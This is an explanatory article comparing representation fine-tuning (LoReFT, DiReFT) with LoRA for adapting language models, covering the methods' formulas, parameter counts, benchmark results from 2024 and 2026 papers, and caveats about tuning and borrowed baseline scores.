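# Why representation fine-tuning has seen little use beside LoRA

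## What LoRA and representation fine-tuning change in a model

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) adapts a language model to a task by training small edits to the vectors the model computes as it processes text, while leaving its weights unchanged. *ReFT* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2024) reported that the technique matched or beat low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the standard method, on several benchmarks with 15 to 65 times fewer trained parameters. But almost all published adapters still use LoRA.

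The puzzle has some interest outside engineering, because ReFT came out of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Wu, Arora and colleagues remark that such research "often struggles to contribute directly to improving models", and they present ReFT as one way round the difficulty. How far it succeeded depends partly on what the method does to a model and on what the parameter count measures. (The abbreviation also stands for reinforced fine-tuning, an unrelated training method.)

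### The frozen model

Ordinary fine-tuning continues training all of a model's weights, so each task needs its own full copy of the model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, a copy takes about 350 gigabytes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduced the file for one GPT-3 task to 35 megabytes this way. A hundred adapted models then need about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

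A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of fixed width and passes it through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, a Meta model used in many of the early comparisons, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state, written h below. Each layer adds its own output to the vector it received, and researchers call the resulting running sum for each token the residual stream. Each layer of LLaMA-7B has seven weight matrices. Four (query, key, value and output) are in its attention part, which carries information between tokens, and three (gate, up and down) are in its MLP part, which works on each token separately.

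Generation has two stages. During prefill the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, and during decode it produces the answer one token at a time. Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) explain in *PreFT* that computing speed limits prefill, while memory traffic limits decode. LoRA normally acts in both stages, but ReFT, as its inventors tested it, acts only during prefill.

### LoRA

LoRA changes what the weight matrices do. For a frozen matrix W and an input vector x, the adapted model computes

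f(x) = Wx + αBAx

where A and B are the trained matrices and α is a fixed scaling constant. If W has n rows and m columns, A has r rows and m columns, and B has n rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B spreads those r numbers back out to full width, so the update can respond to only r independent directions in the input and can push the output along only r directions. The saving is easy to see on a square matrix of width 4,096. Such a matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 pair A and B has 65,536.

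Hu, Shen and colleagues start B at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins. They also divide α by r so that changing the rank does not require retuning the other settings. They expected a small r to work because they hypothesized that the weight change required to learn a new task has low rank, even where the weights themselves do not. On GPT-3, whose width is 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

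The formula doesn't specify which matrices get an adapter, and practice varies. Hu, Shen and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the MLP for later work. The survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) gives the common recipe for LLaMA models as ranks 4 to 16 on the query, key and value matrices, sometimes with the MLP added. Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation page for PEFT, the company's library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, gives query and value as the default and includes a setting that covers every linear layer. These choices considerably affect the parameter count. BA has the same shape as W, so a user can add the two after training.

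### From a test of a network to a way of training one

The formula for ReFT comes from an experiment that interpretability researchers run on trained networks, called an interchange intervention or activation patching. They use it to test whether certain hidden values carry an intermediate quantity that they suspect the network computes on the way to its answer. They record those values while the network runs on one input, then run it on another input and overwrite the same values with the recorded ones. If the values carry the quantity, the output should change just as it would if that quantity alone had changed.

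It is hard to know which values to overwrite, because a quantity need not be stored in any particular neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network with two hidden neurons that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network gets all four cases right by rotating the input vector by 20 degrees, adding the two resulting hidden values, subtracting 1.8, and outputting "true" if the result is above zero.

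The input (0, 1) gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94. A researcher can replace the first with 0.60, its value for the input (1, 1). If the first neuron stood for the first input, the output should now be "true", because both inputs would count as 1. But the sum comes to −0.26, and the output is "false". If the researcher first rotates the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, makes the swap there, and rotates the result forward again, the sum comes to 0.08 and the output is "true". This shows that the hidden vector held the first input along a slanted direction.

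In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method of Geiger and colleagues, finds one by gradient descent. Training keeps the network frozen and adjusts only the rotation, so that the output after each swap matches what the researcher's hypothesis predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis. On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, the search found rotations under which the swaps had the predicted effect every time, while a brute-force search through groups of neurons reached at most 60%. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) then applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA-7B, with the size of the subspace also learned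 during training.

For a single subspace the swap has a compact form:

h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

Here h is the hidden state under test and s is the hidden state at the matching place for the other input. R is a matrix with r rows, each as wide as the hidden state. The rows are orthonormal, meaning each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Rh gives the r coordinates of h in the subspace. The bracket is the difference between the new coordinates and the old, and multiplying it by Rᵀ, the transpose of R, turns it into a vector as wide as the hidden state.

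LoReFT, the main ReFT method, keeps everything in this formula except the second input:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

LoReFT replaces Rs with Wh + b, where W is a trained matrix of the same shape as R (unrelated to the frozen W in the LoRA formula) and b is a trained list of r numbers. The rows of R are orthonormal, so RRᵀ is the identity, and multiplying the whole expression by R cancels the two Rh terms and leaves Wh + b. The edit therefore replaces the coordinates inside the subspace with Wh + b and changes nothing outside it. Distributed alignment search is used to find out what the subspace encodes and takes the replacement from another input, whereas in LoReFT both the subspace and the replacement are trained to lower the error on a task.

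Searching a network for a mechanism is closer to fine-tuning it than the difference in purpose suggests. As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks with random weights, and it failed when the hidden layer was small. But when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, a trained rotation could steer even a random network partway towards the desired outputs. This is a problem for interpretability researchers, because the search may be exploiting spare structure rather than finding a mechanism the network uses. Someone who only wants to improve the outputs need not care about that distinction.

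Wu, Arora and colleagues also tested a simpler method, DiReFT:

h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ and W₂ are unconstrained trained matrices with r rows, and the edit adds a vector to h without first removing anything. Dropping the requirement that rows be orthonormal makes training faster but slightly lowers scores in most of the ReFT paper's experiments. At equal rank, LoReFT and DiReFT can represent exactly the same edits. Any LoReFT edit is a DiReFT edit with W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R, and one can rewrite any DiReFT edit in LoReFT form by choosing orthonormal rows that span the same directions as W₂. Any gap between their scores must therefore come from training.

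### Where an edit applies

Wu, Arora and colleagues describe DiReFT as LoRA applied directly to hidden states. It still differs from LoRA in where it acts. LoRA has to modify a weight matrix, and the residual stream has none. The closest LoRA can get is the attention output matrix, whose product is added directly to the stream. An update there depends on what the attention heads have just computed, whereas a ReFT edit depends on the whole running sum in the stream.

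A ReFT edit is defined by a function (the LoReFT or DiReFT formula with its trained values), the layer where it applies, and the token positions it changes. It overwrites the hidden states at those positions as soon as the layer has produced them, and all later layers work from the altered versions. In the 2024 experiments, the positions were the first and last few tokens of the prompt, from one to eleven at each end depending on the setting. The number of edited positions therefore does not depend on the prompt's length, and nothing is edited during decode.

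Edits to the prompt's hidden states can affect the whole answer because every generated token attends back to the prompt. Still, *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), an informal account of the work by Wu, Arora and colleagues, calls it unexpected that these edits are enough to control a long answer. To test how much text a single edit could make LLaMA-7B reproduce, they removed the Wh term from a rank-1 LoReFT and trained it on the opening of *Alice in Wonderland*. One such edit, at almost any layer, was enough for up to 2,048 tokens. They could not fully explain this, but guessed that pretraining supplies the abilities and fine-tuning mostly moves the model into the right region of its outputs.

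ReFT usually acts only on chosen token positions, more by convention than because its formula requires it. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues describe both LoRA and DiReFT by a function, a set of target modules and a set of positions. They apply LoRA to prompt tokens only and DiReFT to every token, and both work.

### Counting the parameters

The claim of 15 to 65 times fewer parameters can be checked for LLaMA-7B, which has about 6.74 billion parameters. A LoReFT edit of rank r has two matrices of r × 4,096 entries each and a vector b of r entries. At rank 8, that makes 65,544 parameters per edit. One edit at each of the 32 layers makes 2,097,408, or 0.031% of the model, which is the percentage Wu, Arora and colleagues report for their reasoning benchmarks. Their chosen LoReFT configuration edits all layers and uses the same edit at both ends of the prompt, and of the ranks they tried (8, 16,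 32 and 64), only 8 gives this percentage. Their DiReFT configuration has the same total, with rank 16 and separate edits for the two ends of the prompt at eight layers.

*ReFT* took its LoRA results, and with them the LoRA setup, from the *LLM-Adapters* benchmark (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). In that benchmark, LoRA on LLaMA-7B did best at rank 32 with adapters in both the attention and the MLP parts. A rank-r adapter has r × (4,096 + 4,096) parameters on an attention matrix and r × (4,096 + 11,008) on an MLP matrix, because the MLP has an inner width of 11,008. At rank 32, adapters on the query, key, value, up and down matrices have 1,753,088 parameters per layer and 56,098,816 in the whole model. That is 0.83% of the base model's parameters, or the published 0.826% if the total includes the adapter.

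The ratio between the two is about 27. It changes with the rank of the LoRA adapter and the matrices it covers:

| Adapter on LLaMA-7B | Rank | Trained parameters | Relative to LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT at all 32 layers | 8 | 2,097,408 | 1 |
| LoRA on query, key, value, up and down | 32 | 56,098,816 | 26.7 |
| LoRA on all seven matrices | 8 | 19,988,480 | 9.5 |
| LoRA on all seven matrices | 1 | 2,498,560 | 1.2 |
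| LoRA on query and value | 8 | 4,194,304 | 2.0 |
| LoRA on query and value | 4 | 2,097,152 | 1.0 |

Published adapter sizes match these sums. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) lists 20 million parameters for a rank-8 adapter on all seven matrices of Llama 2 7B, which has the same dimensions. *LLaMA-Adapter* (2023) lists 4.2 million for Alpaca-LoRA, an early and popular adapter, at its default rank of 8, and 2.1 million at rank 4. The rank-4 version has 256 fewer parameters than the LoReFT adapter.

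The low end of the published range, a factor of about 15, comes from RoBERTa, a small text classifier, where LoRA trained parameters equal to 0.239% of the model's total and LoReFT trained 0.015%. The high end, a factor of 65, comes from an instruction-following test on Llama 2 7B, where LoRA trained 0.1245% and LoReFT at half its usual rank trained 0.0019%. At its usual rank, LoReFT trained 0.0039%, which makes the factor 32.

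Rank 32 is still a fair baseline. Hu, Wang and colleagues chose it because average accuracy on their arithmetic problems rose from 60.0% at rank 8 to 61.9% at rank 32, and it is reasonable to compare a new method with the strongest known LoRA. But they were looking for accuracy and had no reason to look for the smallest adapter that would work. A higher rank does not always improve results much, either. In the *LLaMA-Adapter* comparison, Alpaca-LoRA's average score stayed between 50.7 and 50.9 at every rank from 2 to 16. The factor of 27 therefore shows that LoReFT can be very small, but only a test of low-rank LoRA on the same tasks can show how small LoRA could have been.

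At two bytes per parameter, the LoReFT adapter takes up about 4 megabytes and the rank-32 LoRA adapter about 112, while the base model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes. Someone who keeps one or two adapters will hardly notice the difference, but someone who keeps thousands might. In *PreFT*, which shares four authors with *ReFT*, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues no longer give LoRA the larger parameter budget. Their main comparison roughly matches the parameter counts by setting LoRA at rank 1 against DiReFT at rank 8 or 16.

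## The benchmark results that introduced representation fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested LoReFT and DiReFT on four kinds of task: multiple-choice commonsense questions, arithmetic word problems, open-ended instructions, and sentence classification from the standard GLUE benchmark. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and each experiment ran on a single GPU. They trained their own methods and took the LoRA scores from earlier papers.

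| Task | Model | LoRA | DiReFT | LoReFT | LoReFT minus LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 79.0 | 80.2 | +5.5 |
| Commonsense | LLaMA-13B | 80.5 | 82.2 | 83.3 | +2.8 |
| Commonsense | Llama 2 7B | 77.6 | 80.9 | 81.8 | +4.2 |
| Commonsense | Llama 3 8B | 80.8 | 85.4 | 86.6 | +5.8 |
| Instructions | Llama 2 7B | 81.48 | 84.85 | 85.60 | +4.12 |
| GLUE | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | 83.2 | 84.2 | −0.5 |
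| GLUE | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 87.4 | 88.2 | +0.1 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 40.6 | 42.6 | −4.3 |
| Arithmetic | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | −1.5 |

*ReFT*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024, claims in its abstract that the new methods "almost always outperform" the best existing ones. That is generous, since LoReFT beat LoRA in six of these nine comparisons, once by only 0.1 points, and lost both arithmetic comparisons.

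### Commonsense questions

The commonsense test comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues, who pooled the training sets of eight question collections into about 170,000 examples. The questions cover everyday physics, people's behavior, school science and the likely endings of short passages. The model is given a question with its options and must output only the label of the right one. In one example, Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria, the model must choose which of them always got the easier cases, and the correct output is just "option2".

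LoReFT had the highest average on all four models. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that handles the magnitude and direction of the weights separately, came closer to it than LoRA did. DoRA averaged 78.1 on LLaMA-7B and 85.2 on Llama 3 8B, which put it 2.1 and 1.4 points behind LoReFT. About half of the LLaMA-7B gap comes from one collection, HellaSwag, where LoReFT scored 93.1 and DoRA 84.8. The gap averages 1.2 points over the other seven. On Llama 3 8B the gap is more even, and LoReFT leads on all eight collections by 0.5 to 2.1 points.

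LoReFT also trained for six passes over the data, while LoRA and DoRA trained for three. Wu, Arora and colleagues repeated the LLaMA runs with three passes and a matching batch size. LoReFT then averaged 79.5 on the 7B model and 83.1 on the 13B model, still ahead of DoRA's 78.1 and 81.5, so the extra training explains little of the result.

The answer format probably helped more. A language model computes the first token of its answer from the last layer's hidden state at the final prompt token, and LoReFT edits the hidden states at the end of the prompt in every layer. When the answer is only a token or two long, these edits act directly on the computation that produces it. High scores on this test show that small edits can steer a choice between options, but they are weak evidence that the edits can guide a long piece of text.

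*LoFT* (2025) tested much smaller LoRA and DoRA adapters, at ranks 4, 2 and 1, on the same eight tasks with LLaMA-7B. Both methods did much worse at these ranks. At rank 2, DoRA averaged 59.8 and scored 9.7% on WinoGrande, where random guessing would give about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that training went wrong, not just that the adapter was too small for the task. The new method in *LoFT*, which also trains low-rank changes to the weights, stayed accurate at rank 1. So LoReFT seems to need fewer parameters than LoRA as people usually train it, but weight updates do not seem to need a high rank in principle.

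### Instructions and sentence classification

For the instruction test, Wu, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of instructions with highly rated answers. They scored the result with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model won 85.60% of these comparisons when fine-tuned with LoReFT, 81.48% with LoRA, and 80.93% with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. After 18 minutes of LoReFT training on 1,000 examples, a 64th of the data, it still won 81.91%.

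This is perhaps the most attractive result in the paper, because the answers could run to 2,048 tokens and training needed so little data. However, the LoRA score comes from *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method called RED. RED multiplies each entry of a hidden state by one trained number and adds another. The RED paper describes applying LoRA only to the query and value matrices, and the published parameter count is consistent with rank 16 there. Hu, Wang and colleagues had found that LoRA does better when it also covers the MLP layers, so LoReFT was compared with a weaker form of LoRA here than in the commonsense test.

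RED is in some ways the more informative comparison. It had already matched LoRA with 32 times fewer parameters, so LoReFT's parameter saving on this test was not new. With an adapter the same size as LoReFT's, RED reached a win rate of 81.69, about four points lower. RED also edits hidden states, but at every token, so LoReFT's advantage must come from the form and placement of its edits or from better tuning.

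LoReFT and LoRA had nearly equal average scores on GLUE with both RoBERTa models, but LoReFT scored lower on the three largest datasets, QQP, MNLI and QNLI. It trailed LoRA on these by 2.2, 1.0 and 0.6 points with RoBERTa-large, and by 3.0, 3.5 and 1.4 points with RoBERTa-base. With RoBERTa-large, LoReFT beat LoRA by 2.5 points on CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, and by 1.2 on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another.

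The losses are more trustworthy than the gains because both methods' scores varied less between random seeds on the three large datasets (standard deviations below one point) than on CoLA and RTE (at least 1.4 points). All the GLUE edits had rank 1. Adapters this small may not be able to make full use of a large dataset, which could explain the losses, but Wu, Arora and colleagues did not test this.

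### Arithmetic

For arithmetic, Hu, Wang and colleagues had assembled about 10,000 training problems with worked solutions by ChatGPT, discarding any that reached a wrong answer. The fine-tuned model writes out its reasoning, but only its final answer is scored. Wu, Arora and colleagues found that test questions from three of the original datasets had leaked into the training data, so they reported results only for the other four.

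| Model and method | GSM8K | MAWPS | SVAMP | AQuA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, LoRA | 37.5 | 79.0 | 52.1 | 18.9 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, LoReFT | 26.0 | 76.2 | 46.8 | 21.4 | 42.6 |
| LLaMA-13B, LoRA | 47.5 | 83.6 | 54.6 | 18.5 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA-13B, LoReFT | 38.1 | 82.4 | 54.2 | 23.6 | 49.6 |

The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that take several steps to solve. LoReFT scored 11.5 points lower than LoRA on the smaller model and 9.4 points lower on the larger one.

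The averages understate how far LoReFT trailed LoRA. AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and all four AQuA results lie between 18.5% and 23.6%. LoReFT's lead on that dataset is therefore weak evidence of any skill at algebra. Without AQuA, the average gap grows from 4.3 points to 6.5 on LLaMA-7B and from 1.5 to 3.7 on LLaMA-13B.

LoReFT scored lower than LoRA despite two advantages. It made twelve passes over the training data, compared with LoRA's three, and with only three passes its averages fell to 39.3 and 48.8. Its settings also came from a search on problems from GSM8K, the dataset on which it did worst relative to LoRA.

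Wu, Arora and colleagues suggest two reasons, the difficulty of the problems and the length of the answers. Length could matter because the method edits hidden states only in the prompt. When the model starts its answer, it attends only to the prompt, where some hidden states carry the trained edits. As the answer grows, more of the context consists of tokens the model has written, whose hidden states are not edited directly. The edits can influence these tokens only through attention, which is also spread over the newer text. LoRA does not have this problem, because its changed weights process every new token.

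Length alone can't explain the results, because the instruction test also allowed long answers and LoReFT did best on it. The *Alice in Wonderland* experiment suggests that the content of the output matters too. The model had very likely seen the book in pretraining. When Wu, Arora and colleagues scrambled the order of its words, recall was much worse, and recall of random tokens failed beyond 128 tokens. A prompt edit can apparently trigger a long text of the kind the model already tends to produce, but it cannot encode much arbitrary content.

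In *What is representation finetuning?*, Wu, Arora and colleagues guess that getting the first few tokens right may be enough. Once an answer has begun in a certain style, its earlier sentences help keep it in that style, whereas each step of a calculation can go wrong on its own. This is plausible, but the 2024 experiments cannot settle it because they all edited only the prompt. A direct test would also edit the generated tokens and leave everything else the same. In the same account, Wu, Arora and colleagues hope that later versions of ReFT will give better control of mathematical reasoning.

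The smaller loss on the 13B model led Wu, Arora and colleagues to suggest that their methods improve with model size. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and the GSM8K gap barely narrowed.

They also used the arithmetic test to find out which parts of the LoReFT formula matter. On LLaMA-7B, adding the same vector to every hidden state averaged 31.3, and overwriting the subspace with constant values averaged 37.1. LoReFT, which makes the new values depend on the hidden state, averaged 42.6. A version that adds Wh + b along orthonormal directions, without first subtracting the old coordinates, averaged 42.9. The subtraction is the part of the formula that comes most directly from the interchange intervention, but it made no measurable difference on this test. The gap was smaller than the variation between seeds, and the 13B model gave a similar result (49.3 against 49.6).

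### Tuning and borrowed scores

A method's settings can affect its benchmark score as much as the method itself. Wu, Arora and colleagues complain that much of the literature on parameter-efficient fine-tuning chooses settings by their scores on the test questions, which rewards overfitting. To avoid this on the two reasoning benchmarks, they set aside the last 300 GSM8K training problems, searched for good settings on LLaMA-7B, and used the best ones unchanged on the 13B model. They then used the same settings, with half as many passes over the training data, for the commonsense runs. LoReFT's success on commonsense is more convincing because they chose its settings on a different kind of task.

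Elsewhere they separated tuning from testing less strictly. For the instruction test, they searched for settings with a different base model (LLaMA-7B), different training data and a different judge (GPT-4 Turbo), but they still picked the settings by their score on AlpacaEval, which was also the final test. On GLUE, they replaced some random seeds for RTE, as Wu, Liu and colleagues had done, and one or two for CoLA, where results were unstable. For QQP on RoBERTa-large, they kept the best of three runs for each seed. They disclose all of these choices, which could not produce a five-point lead but are enough to make a 0.1-point lead meaningless.

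The borrowed LoRA scores are harder to judge. Copying them was normal practice, and *SARA* (2024) prints the same commonsense averages for LoRA, 74.7 and 80.5. They don't look unusually low, since *DoRAN* (2025) lists 74.1 and 80.2 for LoRA on the same two models. But rankings can change with the setup. *ChainDoRA* (2026) compares LoRA and DoRA on LLaMA-7B under identical settings, with about 15,000 training examples and seven commonsense tasks. LoRA averaged 69.9 and DoRA 69.4, whereas DoRA led by 3.4 points in the scores that Wu, Arora and colleagues copied. *ChainDoRA* warns against using this result to judge the two methods in general, but the reversed ranking does suggest caution about LoReFT's lead of one or two points over DoRA.

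A starker example appears in an appendix to *ReFT*, which compares LoReFT with VeRA, a variant of LoRA with fewer trainable parameters, on six GLUE tasks. With baseline scores taken from the VeRA paper, LoRA averages 86.6 on RoBERTa-base and LoReFT 83.6. In the main GLUE results, which use the scores of Wu, Liu and colleagues, LoRA averages only 83.4 on the same six tasks. LoReFT therefore roughly ties with LoRA or loses by three points, depending on which LoRA scores are used. Wu, Arora and colleagues fairly object that the VeRA experiments kept the best training pass as measured on the evaluation data, which could inflate the scores, but the true size of the gap remains unknown.

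The two methods also differed in how many settings were available for tuning. Hu, Wang and colleagues tried four ranks and three placements for LoRA, at one learning rate and with three passes over the data. They chose among these using the same arithmetic scores they reported, which may have inflated LoRA's score on that test. For LoReFT, Wu, Arora and colleagues list seven learning rates, five training lengths, six choices of token positions and four sets of layers, which together with the remaining settings allow 604,800 combinations. Nobody would try them all, but LoReFT had more chances than LoRA to get a good learning rate. Wu, Arora and colleagues call for benchmarks in which each method gets the same computing budget or time for tuning and no selection uses test data, rules that would have made their own comparison easier to interpret.

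Anyone using the method also faces the large search space, which Wu, Arora and colleagues list as a limitation and hope to search automatically. They advise starting with all layers and a low rank, such as 4, and then removing layers. Editing a single position always did worse than editing several, but editing too many could slow training. The first preprint added to early readers' difficulty by swapping two of its tables of settings. The page for the accompanying software, Stanford NLP's *pyreft* (2024), includes the correction and points to the training logs.

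### What the tests covered

The results were most useful to someone with one GPU who wanted a model of 7 to 13 billion parameters to choose between labels or answer in a new style, possibly with very little training data. Wu, Arora and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on five examples to imitate GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost every request. The adapter had 32,772 parameters and training took less than 30 seconds. The evidence that it worked is a set of sample answers, without scores.

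Only the arithmetic benchmark tested long reasoning, and its results favored LoRA. No benchmark tested writing code. All of the training taught models to reproduce reference answers or labels, so the results do not show whether ReFT works with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied LLaMA models and had not tried models that handle images. They also tested no model above 13 billion parameters, although the commonsense benchmark can be used with larger ones. *Dual LoRA* (2025) uses it with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

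Speed would also have mattered to companies that run adapted models for many customers. Wu, Arora and colleagues measured how long LLaMA-7B took to generate 256 tokens with and without edits. Rank-8 edits at ten layers, on the last prompt token only, added about 0.05 seconds. The LoReFT setup that produced the reasoning scores edited more than this, covering all 32 layers and several positions. Wu, Arora and colleagues also did not test a server handling many requests at once, each with its own adapter.

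## Later comparisons with LoRA and the difficulty of tuning

In May 2026, two years after the first ReFT results, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues reported two faults in the original method. The adapter disturbed the model even before training, and the best learning rate (the size of each training step) changed with the adapter's rank. LoRA largely avoids both problems. The researchers repaired ReFT and compared it with LoRA on more equal terms than the 2024 tests had.

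### Starting from zero

LoRA starts with one of its matrices at zero, but the original ReFT software filled its matrices with random values. In LoReFT, this made Wh + b random at first, so each edit replaced part of a hidden state with meaningless values. The early part of training then had to undo the effect of these edits.

The repair for LoReFT is to start with W equal to R and b at zero. The edit is then

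Rᵀ(Rh + 0 − Rh) = 0

and the hidden state does not change. For DiReFT, whose edit is W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), W₁ and b start at zero and W₂ starts with random orthonormal rows. W₂ cannot start at zero too, because then no parameter would receive a gradient and training would never begin.

The trouble with learning rates comes from Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its own size, so its first step moves every parameter up or down by about the learning rate, η. In DiReFT, that step takes each of the r numbers in W₁h + b from zero to the same size, η(‖h‖₁ + 1), where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in h. A list of r equally large numbers has √r times the length of a single one, and multiplying by W₂ᵀ preserves that length because the rows of W₂ are orthonormal. The edit therefore has length

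η(‖h‖₁ + 1)√r

At the same learning rate, a rank-16 adapter's first step moves the hidden state four times as far as a rank-1 adapter's. Multiplying the edit by 1/√r, where r is the rank, removes the difference.

The proof covers only DiReFT and only the first step, and it depends on which matrix starts at zero. Elsewhere, the paper describes the software as starting with W₂ at zero and W₁ random, and the same kind of calculation then gives roughly 1/r.

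Lanpouthakoun and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, training the old and new versions of LoReFT and DiReFT on 50,000 examples from Tülu-3, a general instruction dataset. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, tried ranks from 1 to 32 and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01, and measured the loss on 500 held-out examples. The loss is low when the model gives the reference text a high probability. With the repair, the best learning rate was nearly the same at every rank, at 0.0003 for DiReFT on the 8B model and 0.001 otherwise. With the old version, the best rate varied across ranks.

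They also found that raising the rank had not reliably improved the original LoReFT, probably, they think, because of its random initialization. The repaired version did improve steadily with rank. The LoReFT configuration behind the 2024 reasoning scores had rank 8, the lowest of the four ranks in the search. If random initialization held back the higher ranks, the method's small parameter count was partly the result of a training problem.

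The repair makes ReFT much easier to tune. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues edit every layer and no longer search for the best few positions, which leaves mostly the rank and the learning rate to tune. Those still need some care. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, DiReFT at a learning rate of 0.001 scored between 34% and 43% at ranks 1 to 4, but below 8% at ranks 8 and 16.

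Lanpouthakoun and colleagues don't compare benchmark scores for the old and new versions, so it is unclear how much the faults lowered ReFT's scores in 2024. After the repair, LoReFT and DiReFT had almost the same loss on the 1B model at rank 1 (0.832 and 0.831), but at rank 128 DiReFT's loss was lower (0.803, against 0.808 for LoReFT). They used DiReFT for their main experiments because they found it the most effective. DiReFT lacks the subtraction and the permanently orthonormal rows that LoReFT took from interpretability work.

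### DiReFT and LoRA at similar sizes

For the fairest comparison with LoRA, DiReFT should edit every token, including those the model generates. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues argue that editing only part of the prompt artificially limits what ReFT can learn. They applied LoRA to all seven weight matrices in each layer. At that setting, rank-1 LoRA has about as many parameters as DiReFT at rank 10 or 11. The nearest pairs in their main loss experiments give DiReFT about one and a half times as many parameters as LoRA:

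| Model and training data | LoRA, rank 1 | DiReFT, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 4 | DiReFT, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Tülu-3 | 0.805 | 0.809 | 0.797 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tülu-3 | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, OpenThoughts | 1.393 | 1.375 | 1.336 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B base, Tülu-3 | 0.898 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3.2 1B base, OpenThoughts | 1.444 | 1.423 | 1.375 | 1.368 |
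| Llama 3.1 8B base, Tülu-3 | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.641 | 0.663 |

These are losses, so lower numbers are better. DiReFT matched or beat LoRA in four of the six smaller pairs, but LoRA won four of the five larger ones. (The paper prints identical LoRA losses for the 8B base model whether LoRA covers every token or only the prompt, so one set is probably a copying error.)

On Tülu-3, LoRA benefited more than DiReFT from extra parameters. With the 1B Instruct model, DiReFT needed rank 64, and about six times as many parameters, to reach the loss of rank-1 LoRA. With the 8B Instruct model, DiReFT at rank 256 still had a slightly higher loss than LoRA at rank 4 (0.618 against 0.617), again using about six times as many parameters. The parameter saving that ReFT showed in 2024 disappears in this comparison, where the LoRA adapter is also small.

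DiReFT did better on OpenThoughts, a dataset of long worked solutions. On the 1B Instruct model, its losses at ranks 8 and 16 were 1.402 and 1.375. Rank-1 LoRA is between these two adapters in both size and loss (1.393).

A lower loss does not always mean better answers. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues also tested how well the base models trained on Tülu-3 followed precise instructions (IFEval) and how they scored on general knowledge (MMLU) and GSM8K. On the 1B model, rank-1 LoRA averaged 17.7 and rank-16 DiReFT 17.5. On the 8B model, DiReFT averaged 52.7 and LoRA 49.6, despite DiReFT's higher loss. Most of that lead came from GSM8K, where DiReFT scored 53.2% and LoRA 44.8%. But changing only the learning rate moved rank-1 DiReFT's GSM8K score on the 8B model from 49.7% to 58.5%, so a lead of eight points could easily come from tuning. The paper's significance tests compare editing the prompt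 with editing everything, not DiReFT with LoRA.

The same group also ran the first ReFT experiments in this record with reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model only for correct answers to math problems or for code that passed its tests. In the closest pair by size, rank-8 DiReFT has about a fifth fewer parameters than rank-1 LoRA on the Llama model and over a third fewer on Qwen:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B, DiReFT | Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA | Qwen2.5-0.5B, DiReFT |
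|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.9 | 52.7 |
| MATH | 14.9 | 17.6 | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 28.1 | 23.8 | 11.6 |

The two methods scored similarly on the math tests, but the MATH results for Llama mean little because the model already scored 17.1% before training. LoRA won both comparisons on HumanEval, a coding test of only 164 problems. Llama's HumanEval scores varied widely with rank. DiReFT rose from 28.1% at rank 8 to 51.2% at rank 32, while LoRA fell from 50.0% to 25.6%.

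One of the LoRA results is also in doubt. The paper gives two GSM8K scores for rank-8 LoRA on Llama, 53.45% and 73.31%, and its text does not explain the difference. DiReFT's best score on the same test was 68.2%, which is either slightly above LoRA's best score or about five points below it, depending on which LoRA figure is right.

### Why arithmetic had gone badly

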